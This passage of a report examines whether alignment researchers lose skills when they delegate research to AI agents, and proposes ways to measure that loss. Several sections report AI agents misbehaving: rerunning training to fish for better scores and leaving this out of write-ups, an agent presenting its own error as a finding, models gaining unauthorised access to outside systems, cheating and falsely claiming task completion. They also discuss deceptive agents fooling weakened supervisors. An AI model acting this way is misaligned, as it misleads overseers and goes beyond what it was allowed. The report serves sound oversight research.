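These students didn't study for longer, but they spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which probably helped them learn the facts. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies of AI and learning. However, many studies in this field test systems designed for teaching, whereas research agents are designed to complete tasks.

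### Asking for explanations or solutions

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

| How the developers used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
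| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The developers chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from these results that people can use it safely as long as they ask for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio or better at picking up new libraries, and those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

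Liu's second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems alone, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. However, the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, which was 12 percentage points more than the people who were never offered it. Choosing not to use the AI couldn't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably better at them, or more motivated, to begin with. A short pretest of easy problems had not detected this difference. The people who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

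In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than students without AI did. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. Students who had used ChatGPT only for help such as explanations still had a small advantage on this test. However, the students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of users had it do the work, probably six or seven people.

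Better evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen learners away from simply getting answers. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the one in Turkey. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, a tutor that guided students worked no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam scores. So what people ask for probably matters, but less reliably than the table of developers suggests.

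### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | What the AI could do | Test without AI | Delay | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Program with a new library | Write all the code | Concepts, reading code, debugging | Same session | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions, reading | Give the answer | More of the same problems | Immediate | −0.20 to −0.45 |
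| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | School mathematics | Give an answer, often wrong | Very similar problems | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | School mathematics | Give hints | Very similar problems | Same session | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic and write an essay | Explain the topic or write the essay | Facts and concepts | Same session, then a week | +0.28, then +0.21 |

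Results differ even on tests taken in the same session as the learning, so the delay before testing can't explain the basic disagreement, though it may still matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later.

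The type of help people asked for explains part of the disagreement. Most of Contractor and Reyes's AI users asked for explanations, whereas most of Liu's asked for answers. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group learned less than the group without AI, even though 21 of the 25 developers whose AI use they could analyse asked for an explanation at some point and only 16 asked for code.

A better explanation is how closely the work that AI took over matched the test. A pupil who lets a chatbot solve an equation misses practice at the skill the exam tests. When ChatGPT drafts a paragraph about carbon capture, the student misses practice at writing but can spend the time reading about carbon capture, which was the subject of the test. On this view, the same tool could harm one of a researcher's skills and help another. An agent that finds and summarises papers might leave the researcher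 more time to understand them, but one that fixes every bug takes away practice at debugging.

The studies also gave participants different incentives. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. A researcher with a deadline probably has incentives closer to those of the developers.

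All of these experiments used chatbots that answer one request at a time. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents leave people even less to do. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

### Competitive programmers over several years

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers years instead of hours. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

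Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release tended to improve more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had reached the finals of two elite contests that ban AI. Among the newer programmers at one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern tended to score slightly higher (p = 0.055).

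Yao attributes these results to the elite contests screening out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise better. The results fit this explanation, but they might also fit others. Someone who solves a problem on the first attempt may be good at it or have picked an easy one. Codeforces had no rule against AI in its own contests until September 2024 and can't enforce the one it has now, so the ratings may partly measure skill with AI. The timing of the shift in how people practised also doesn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. By "erosion", Yao means that people fail to develop skills, not that they lose skills they already had.

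### The missing evidence on experts

Outside medicine, hardly anyone has tested experienced knowledge workers without AI both before and after a long period of using it.

The nearest example is a trial with patent lawyers. Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* describes a plan to give junior and expert lawyers a specialised tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims, along with training in using it. According to Yao, the tool improved the lawyers' drafting over three months. On a later task without the tool, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly.

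This is some reassurance that experts can learn from AI without losing their own skills. But three months is short compared with a career, and the training may have helped as much as the tool. Yao also mentions call-centre workers who used an AI assistant. When it was down, they still handled chats faster than before they had it, although experience on the job may explain some of the improvement.

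AI companies have records of millions of conversations with skilled workers, but Fan argues that such records can't fill the gap. If a researcher asks an agent to repair a failed training run and the repair works, the company can see the request and the result, but not whether the researcher could have found the fault alone, now or two years earlier. Asking the researcher may not help much. In Bastani's experiment, pupils who had used the chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, and pupils who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

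Fan proposes a study that would link people's AI usage records, with their consent, to their results on separate tests taken without AI. It would also randomly vary whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt. This would be much better than using usage records alone, although Fan is mainly interested in people who are still learning.

### How to measure skill decay in researchers

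A study of alignment researchers could test experienced people from several laboratories every six months for three years. In each test, they would work alone on experiments with planted errors, such as a bug in the scoring code or a transcript in which the model has recognised the test. Because the organisers planted the errors, they would know how many each person missed. Each round would need new problems of equal difficulty, so that nobody could improve just by remembering the old ones.

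A comparison group would be hard to find because few researchers would give up agents for three years. Instead, the study could randomise which skill each person keeps practising. Half would debug by hand for a few hours a week and leave transcript reading to their agents, and the other half would do the reverse. If each skill declined mainly in the group that had stopped practising it, a harder test or a general loss of interest couldn't easily explain the result.

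The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each needs about 16/*d*² people. If researchers typically find 70 of 100 planted errors, with a standard deviation of 15, a loss of 0.3 standard deviations is four or five errors. Detecting it would take about 178 people in each group. If everyone also took a first test whose scores had a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them would multiply this number by 1 − 0.7², or about half, reducing it to 91. A single laboratory might struggle to find that many experienced alignment researchers, so several would have to cooperate.

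The organisers would also have to separate lost skill from lack of effort. They could pay for each error found and record which files people opened. They could then give everyone an hour of practice and test them again. Someone who returns to their old score after an hour was rusty, and rustiness matters much less in alignment research than in a cockpit. The test should also have people work with an agent that makes mistakes on unfamiliar problems, to find out whether those who have got worse at working alone also do worse with the agent.

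Somebody would need to watch the participants or record their screens to make sure that those assigned to work without AI did so. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment on one online platform, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. Researchers who rely on agents every day might find AI just as hard to resist.

Even a well-run study would miss any skill people had lost before their first test, as the study of Boeing 747 pilots did. Laboratories could reduce this problem by including researchers who are just starting to hand over a task to AI, such as designing evaluations.

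## Which alignment research skills do these precedents put at risk?

Nobody has studied skill loss among alignment researchers, so predictions have to come from other professions. These precedents suggest that the most harmful losses will be in diagnosing surprising results and reading raw model outputs. Researchers will probably forget programming syntax sooner, but with little harm.

### Four questions about a skill

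The risk of losing a skill may depend on how often people still practise it. Pilots who made about three landings a month flew less accurately by hand than those who made 17.

Does feedback arrive? The accountants got much less of it once software had nearly ended queries from the tax office.

Can people check the output cheaply without the skill? A student who could never have found an antiderivative can still differentiate one.

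Does supervision depend on it? Hardly any programmer needs assembly language to tell whether a program works.

Practice and feedback mostly determine whether a skill weakens. Whether losing it does harm depends more on how easily people can check the work and on what their supervisors need to know.

Some evidence suggests that a supervisor's own skill matters. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews an evaluation of people doing professional tasks with AI agents. With the agent's help, the most skilled quarter outperformed the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter did so in 27%. The evaluators estimated skill from the same results, which exaggerates the contrast. However, a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, also covered in the review, found that adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task.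 A researcher who falls well behind an agent may therefore make its decisions worse by intervening.

### What agents still get wrong

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas chatbots adopt. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and clearly rejected both.

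The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers found many of the flaws the human graders later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

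Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test that was easier to score, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in this kind of research, so its result may be weak evidence of what such models could do. Like some agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. In its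 working notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such cheating. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis's had to satisfy a reviewer. If so, researchers need to be most suspicious of the well-measured tasks that seem safest to delegate.

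Newer models are not yet good enough to work unsupervised either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for employees, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements for employees on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Some of these weaknesses may not last long. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try.

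### Applying the questions

| Skill | Still practised? | Does feedback arrive? | Cheap check without the skill? | Needed for supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling syntax and library details | Rarely | Within seconds | Yes, run the code | Hardly |
| Debugging training runs | Mostly hard cases | Quickly for crashes, slowly for silent faults | Only for crashes | Sometimes |
| Reading raw model outputs | Less and less | Seldom | No | Yes |
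| Designing controls | Often, for now | Late or never | No | Yes |
| Statistical judgement | Sometimes | When someone repeats the experiment | Partly | Yes |
| Diagnosing surprising results | Less often | Slowly | Seldom | Yes |
| Constructing conceptual arguments | Varies by person | Only from critics | No | Yes |
| Choosing research questions | Often | Slowly, but faster than before | No | Yes |

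The predictions below cover the next three years and assume that researchers keep delegating about as much work to AI as they do now. High confidence means roughly an 85% chance of being right, moderate 70% and low 55%. These numbers are judgements, since no study of another profession gives a probability for alignment research.

### Coding and debugging

Researchers will very likely forget much of the syntax and library detail they now know, with little harm. Programmers' loss of assembly language skills is a close precedent, and a researcher who forgets a function's name can look it up. In one of Kirgis's projects, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent fixed them by itself.

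Knowing how a library behaves matters more than remembering its commands. If a library silently cuts off long transcripts, the code still runs, and a researcher who never learned about the limit has no reason to suspect that text is missing. The prediction is only that forgetting commands does little harm. It would be wrong if researchers who had forgotten the syntax missed more planted bugs than equally experienced colleagues who remembered it, even with the documentation open.

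Experienced researchers who stop debugging training runs will probably lose the skill the way pilots do when they stop flying by hand. They will get slower and less sure, then recover most of the skill after a few weeks of practice (moderate confidence). Newcomers are more likely never to develop the skill (moderate confidence). The closest precedent for them is the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study, where the gap between those with and without AI was widest on debugging.

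The harm would come from faults that produce no error message. If a bug attaches the wrong labels to some of the training data, the model still trains but scores poorly, and researchers conclude that the idea was bad. The prediction for newcomers who have always had agents would be wrong if they found such faults as often as earlier researchers did at the same career stage. The prediction for veterans would be wrong if their loss of skill remained after a month of practice.

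### Reading outputs and judging numbers

Researchers will almost certainly read fewer raw outputs, because the decline has already begun. Those who nearly stop will become worse at noticing what is odd in them, though confidence in this is only moderate. In the closest precedent, British breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI hadn't flagged, probably without having lost any skill. Researchers may likewise spend a long time missing problems that AI doesn't flag before any real loss of skill.

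Some people in the field think the decay has started. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models. It predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. Reports from Anthropic's employees fit the prediction about volume, but no experiment so far fully supports the claim about lost ability.

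Reading a few transcripts can still catch a common fault. If a share *p* of transcripts contains the fault, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen transcripts contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 22% of transcripts contain the fault, a sample of ten has a 92% chance of including it. If only 1% do, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance, and it takes about 300 transcripts to reach 95%. Even when the sample includes the fault, the reader still has to recognise it.

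Reading final reports is a poor substitute for reading transcripts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The reruns in Epoch's experiment are a good example, because the evidence was in the models' working notes. The prediction of skill loss would be wrong if researchers who had left transcripts to agents for two years spotted as many planted oddities as colleagues who had kept reading them.

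Researchers will probably forget how to do statistical calculations, as pupils might forget long division, but keep a rough sense of how much results vary if they still see repeated runs. Confidence in this prediction is moderate. The precedents are estimation in school mathematics and hand calculation in engineering.

Suppose the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the true mean, even if the method being tested has no effect. A researcher who knows this can quickly discount a 1.5-point gain, but only after learning that there were ten runs. The prediction would be wrong if researchers who saw repeated runs every week were fooled by a best-of-ten score as easily as researchers who never saw repeated runs.

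### Controls and surprising results

The Hartford roof is the closest precedent for designing controls. It shows how much damage one unexamined assumption can do, but not how quickly people lose the habit of looking for such assumptions.

Experienced researchers will probably lose little of their skill at designing tests, because they still use it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people designed the tests even though agents did nearly everything else. Confidence in this prediction is low, because people may not keep that job and because they get poor feedback on it, since a test with a missing control usually still produces a clean result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that agents will eventually define the measures of alignment that they then try to improve. Newcomers who only approve agents' designs may never learn to make their own. The prediction about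 experienced researchers would be wrong if those who still wrote their own designs got steadily worse marks from graders who didn't know when each design was written.

Experienced researchers seem most likely to suffer a harmful loss of skill in diagnosing surprising results. Nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study remarked that an instrument was wrong, but many didn't find out which one or why. Researchers who use an AI agent may not even remark that something is wrong, because the agent delivers a surprising result with an explanation attached. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, while running a preliminary experiment, set too low a limit on how much text the models under test could produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

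A researcher who had designed that experiment by hand would have run into the empty answers and had to ask why they were empty. Someone who reads the agent's conclusion gets that practice only if the conclusion seems wrong.

This conclusion warrants moderate confidence, partly because nobody tested Casner's pilots before they flew automated aircraft. Agents also diagnose some surprising results well. In one of Kirgis's projects, a second test seemed to reverse the main finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found an error. If agents become reliable at this, the loss of skill among researchers will matter less. If researchers found the causes of planted anomalies as often and as quickly after two years of delegating as they did before, that would show they had not lost the skill.

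### Arguments and research questions

Alignment research also relies on arguments that no single experiment settles. For example, if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers have to construct such an argument, find the step that might fail and decide what evidence would support or weaken it.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how machine translation turned many translators from authors into editors. Repairing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than writing a fresh translation, and people who mostly edit get less practice at writing. This is a position paper about freelancers and includes no tests of translators' skill, so it supports only a low-confidence prediction that researchers who mostly edit agents' arguments will get worse at building their own.

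There are better reasons to worry about the harm if that happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that reviewers may approve wrong answers on vague, hard-to-supervise tasks. Smooth prose makes this worse. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) concludes from research on new products that people rate fluent AI ideas higher whatever their quality.

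Fluent writing doesn't always hide a bad argument. One of Kirgis's agents tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. But Nguyen had spent months on the same question, which few supervisors will have done. The prediction that editing agents' drafts weakens researchers' own arguments would be wrong if, after two years of such editing, critics found those arguments no easier to break than before.

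Choosing research questions has no close precedent. The nearest is probably the rocket engineers who wouldn't abandon a detailed CAD model. An agent can turn a weak question into an impressive-looking project overnight, and researchers might be similarly reluctant to drop it. Experienced researchers will probably lose none of this skill and may improve, because they will still choose questions all the time and will find out sooner how their choices turned out. Confidence in this prediction is low.

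However, their questions may become more alike. De Freitas and colleagues explain that reading a model's suggestions can keep people from recalling ideas they would otherwise have had, and that separate sessions with a model tend to produce similar ideas. Agents' own questions are not yet a good replacement. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality. The kind of research they did also depended on the one or two sentences that described the area. The optimistic prediction would be wrong if experts who didn't know who had chosen each question judged heavy users' new questions less important than their old ones.

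### A control group with different prompts

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has reduced deception. The trained model deceived the user in 18% of 400 test conversations, compared with 30% of 400 for a control model trained on ordinary data. But the agent reused a template from training for the trained model's test prompts, so only those prompts included the sentence "Tell the user the truth, even if it is unwelcome."

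A proper comparison would have tried both models with both prompts. In this invented case, it would have given these rates of deception:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | 30% | 19% |
| Trained model | 29% | 18% |

The agent compared the top left with the bottom right and found a 12-point fall. The sentence accounts for about 11 of those points. The training accounts for the other one, a difference well within the range of chance.

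Neither remembering syntax nor being good at debugging training runs would expose the mistake, because the code does what the agent intended and the training went well. Someone who read the code that builds the prompts might notice it, but they would need to ask what the code was for rather than whether it worked.

Statistical skill could even mislead a researcher here. The standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so the fall is four times as large as expected from chance. Running ten times as many conversations would cut the standard error to about one point and make the result look more certain, even though the training didn't cause the difference, which is real.

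Reading raw outputs would work if the researcher read the prompts as well as the replies, and did so for both models. One conversation from each might be enough, because the sentence is in every prompt for one model and in none for the other. A researcher who read only the trained model's replies, even 50 of them, would see an honest model and miss the difference in the prompts.

Skill at designing controls is the most dependable protection, because a researcher who has it habitually asks what differs between the two groups besides the training, and would ask for the prompts before looking at the result. Skill at diagnosing surprising results helps only if someone is surprised, and a lab that hoped the method would work may not be. That skill would become useful later, when another team tried the method without the sentence and found no benefit.

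Skill at choosing questions wouldn't help here, since the question was a good one. Conceptual skill wouldn't directly reveal the mismatch, but it would help with a problem that remains after someone fixes the mismatch. A model that stops deceiving people when told to be truthful may just be following an instruction, and might deceive them again if given a different one.

The lab could ask another agent to review the experiment, and that agent might well spot the difference in prompts. Judging by Kirgis's results, though, it might list the difference among minor problems, such as an unlabelled axis or a missing citation. The researcher would then have to recognise that the difference in prompts overturns the result.

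### Could more experiments improve judgement?

Agents may also give researchers more chances to learn. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Willison (2026), describes having "something close to a magic box" that returns a first answer to a question with almost no human effort. Researchers can now find out whether an idea is promising with Claude Code and a few days of computing, instead of putting together a clumsy test or asking a student to run one.

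This argument is serious because slow feedback has always made research judgement hard to learn. A researcher who tests four ideas a year has few chances to discover which of their hunches are good. With 40, they could learn in a year what used to take ten. The senior patent lawyers are an encouraging precedent, since they did better without the tool after using it for three months.

But the answers have to be right often enough to learn from. Suppose a quarter of a researcher's ideas would work. If the researcher tests four a year by hand, carefully enough to detect 80% of the good ones, they get 0.8 successes on average. If agents test 40 a year but detect only 30% of the good ones because they work hastily, the average rises to three. That is better for the lab, but it may harm the researcher's judgement by teaching them to distrust good hunches, since seven in ten good ideas now look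 like failures, compared with two in ten before.

The hasty tests in this example resemble how Kirgis's agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses on thin evidence. More careful testing may be fairly cheap, since those agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. With tests as careful as the old ones, 40 ideas would give eight successes and much better feedback.

A lab could test whether its researchers' judgement is improving by having them record a forecast before each experiment, then comparing the forecasts with results that someone has checked. If agents speed up learning, the forecasts should improve faster than they did when people ran fewer experiments. Comparing forecasts with the agents' own summaries wouldn't work, because a researcher could get better at predicting what an agent will report without getting better at predicting what is true.

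## Where do the cockpit and clinic comparisons fail for alignment research?

The comparisons fail mainly because pilots have to act quickly and may have to fly by hand, whereas a researcher can usually stop an experiment to think and may never need to redo an agent's work unaided. In other ways, skill loss is more worrying in alignment research than in the cockpit, because wrong conclusions can go unnoticed for a long time and a misaligned agent might mislead the people who check its work.

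### Time to stop and investigate

Skill decay is much less worrying in alignment research than in a cockpit because researchers have more time to respond. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, whereas a researcher who gets an odd result can pause the experiment, ask a colleague and come back to it two days later. If a rusty researcher takes three days to find a bug that would once have taken one, the lab loses two days and the researcher gets some practice. Extra time is less help to newcomers who never developed the skill, since they may not know what to look for.

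Time to investigate also doesn't help until somebody knows that something is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic could have stopped the tests, but it found the incidents only by searching transcripts afterwards.

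Researchers sometimes face deadlines as well. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A company that has to decide by Friday whether to release a model may give its researchers less time than they need, though still far more than a pilot gets.

### No agreed measure of good judgement

Many alignment questions have no measure comparable to those used in aviation and medicine. An examiner can fail a pilot who strays more than one dot from the landing beam, and a hospital can compare its doctors' adenoma detection rates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, and deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy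 tasks are still easy to judge, such as spotting a bus in a photograph. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically flawed, as it is when deciding how much a model's honesty in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

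The lack of standards mostly makes skill loss harder to predict. A lab can plant bugs in code and count how many its researchers find, but it can't count how often they misjudge what an honesty test shows, because nobody has a list of the right answers. It also can't assume that they judged these results well before they had agents. Pilots had to pass flying tests before they began to lose practice, but nobody ever certified alignment researchers' judgement in this way, so they may have less skill to lose.

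The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the problem affects only part of the field. Replying to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he says much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. That seems right for most experiments on current models, but less clearly right for using those experiments to draw conclusions about a more capable model.

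Finished projects could provide some of the missing answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research that is too recent for them to have learned about. A lab could test people similarly by giving them the notes and data from a project they hadn't read about and asking what the researchers eventually found.

### Errors that stay hidden

Doctors, like researchers, tend to find out about their mistakes much later than pilots do. A growth that a doctor misses may take years to become cancer, and the doctor may never find out. Hospitals partly make up for this by tracking how often doctors detect growths. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so their skills could decline for years without their noticing.

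Scientists often correct their mistakes eventually. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and their mistake put nobody in danger in the meantime. Researchers who wrongly conclude that an advanced model is safe, however, may discover the error only after a company has released the model and it has done serious harm.

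Even errors about simple facts can take a long time to surface. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but staff found it only in August, after assembling transcripts for METR and discovering a set the search had missed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, or automated filter, that it had not noticed earlier. A mistaken belief about what an honesty test measures could last much longer than one about whether a model reached the internet, which has a definite answer.

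Agents might shorten some of these delays by making experiments easier to repeat. Repeating them would expose lucky results and some coding mistakes, but if the original experiment lacked a necessary control, an agent that repeats it will usually get the same misleading result.

### Methods that change within months

The pilots in Casner's study had trouble with radio-beacon navigation, a task that had changed little since they learned it. Alignment research changes much faster, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as quickly as before suggests that the pace is increasing. This makes skill loss harder to predict, because a skill may be obsolete before anyone has measured how fast it fades. A three-year study that began now might end up testing people on tasks that nobody does any more.

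Rapid change also makes past experience less useful. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A researcher who has learned to look for such statements would have to learn other ways to catch misalignment if models stopped making them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. The first operators of automated plants could rely on their old skills for years, but alignment researchers may need to keep reading the outputs of new models to stay competent.

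Tests of automated research also go out of date. The cybersecurity post reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to be informative. More then depends on the judgement of staff, and Bowkis and colleagues note that safety assessments can draw on surveys of research staff. This is awkward when those staff are getting less practice. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

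### No need to redo everything by hand

A pilot has to be able to fly without the autopilot because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A lab whose agents stopped working could wait until they were running again. Its staff couldn't run 10,000 experiments a year by hand even if they had kept all their skills. For both reasons, it is less worrying if they lose the skills needed to carry out experiments.

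The harder case is a lab that still has its agents but no longer trusts them. It would need to know which of their past results to believe, and repeating a sample would tell it a good deal. Suppose agents have produced 2,000 results and 5% are wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong result. If each result takes a week to repeat by hand, checking the sample takes 60 weeks of work, while repeating all 2,000 would take about 40 years. The lab would therefore need a few people who could run an experiment from start to finish, though perhaps only rarely. The accounting firm had a similar need when it dropped its software, but the one colleague who had kept up with the rules soon left.

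### An agent with a stake in the result

Unlike an autopilot, a misaligned research agent might have something to gain by appearing to work well, if it had aims that its supervisors would object to and they relied on its results to make decisions. It could then produce work that looked sound but led them to the wrong conclusion. Pilots and doctors haven't had to deal with this, so their experience can't show how well researchers would cope.

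Skill loss is more worrying if an AI agent might be trying to mislead its supervisors. When ordinary automation fails, some of its errors happen to be easy to see. A deceptive agent would favour errors that its supervisors were likely to miss. The worse they became at checking, the less capable it would need to be to fool them.

Practice may not protect people from an agent that is far more capable than they are and can deceive experts. The lab would then need other protections, such as limiting what the agent can do and checking its claims with separate experiments. But today's models often cheat clumsily, and a person who knows what to look for can catch many of these attempts. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks give models an unusual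 reason to cheat, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work.

Agents can also mislead people without any hidden aim. If training rewards work that people approve of, it tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they don't. Some of the agents' errors may also differ from those human colleagues make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden aim, in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name might reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer might never think to check the file name.

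Autopilots have no stake in the result, but they have still misled people. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that aircraft flew into terrain while their autopilots were following their specifications exactly. The commenter adds that engineers needed human-factors researchers from outside their field to identify problems such as mode confusion, in which a crew misunderstands what the automation is set to do. In alignment research, someone likewise has to check whether an agent's instructions were right, as well as whether the agent followed them.

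### How uncertain is the evidence about current models?

Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether current models would mislead their supervisors in important ways. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

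This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. The review shows that a lab can't dismiss the loss of checking skills on the grounds that its agents are known to be honest, though it doesn't show that the models are misaligned. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it may rise as those abilities improve.

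Part of the uncertainty comes from how to combine different kinds of evidence. In its report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed. It supports this with four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These draw on earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Together they can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on how independent they are.

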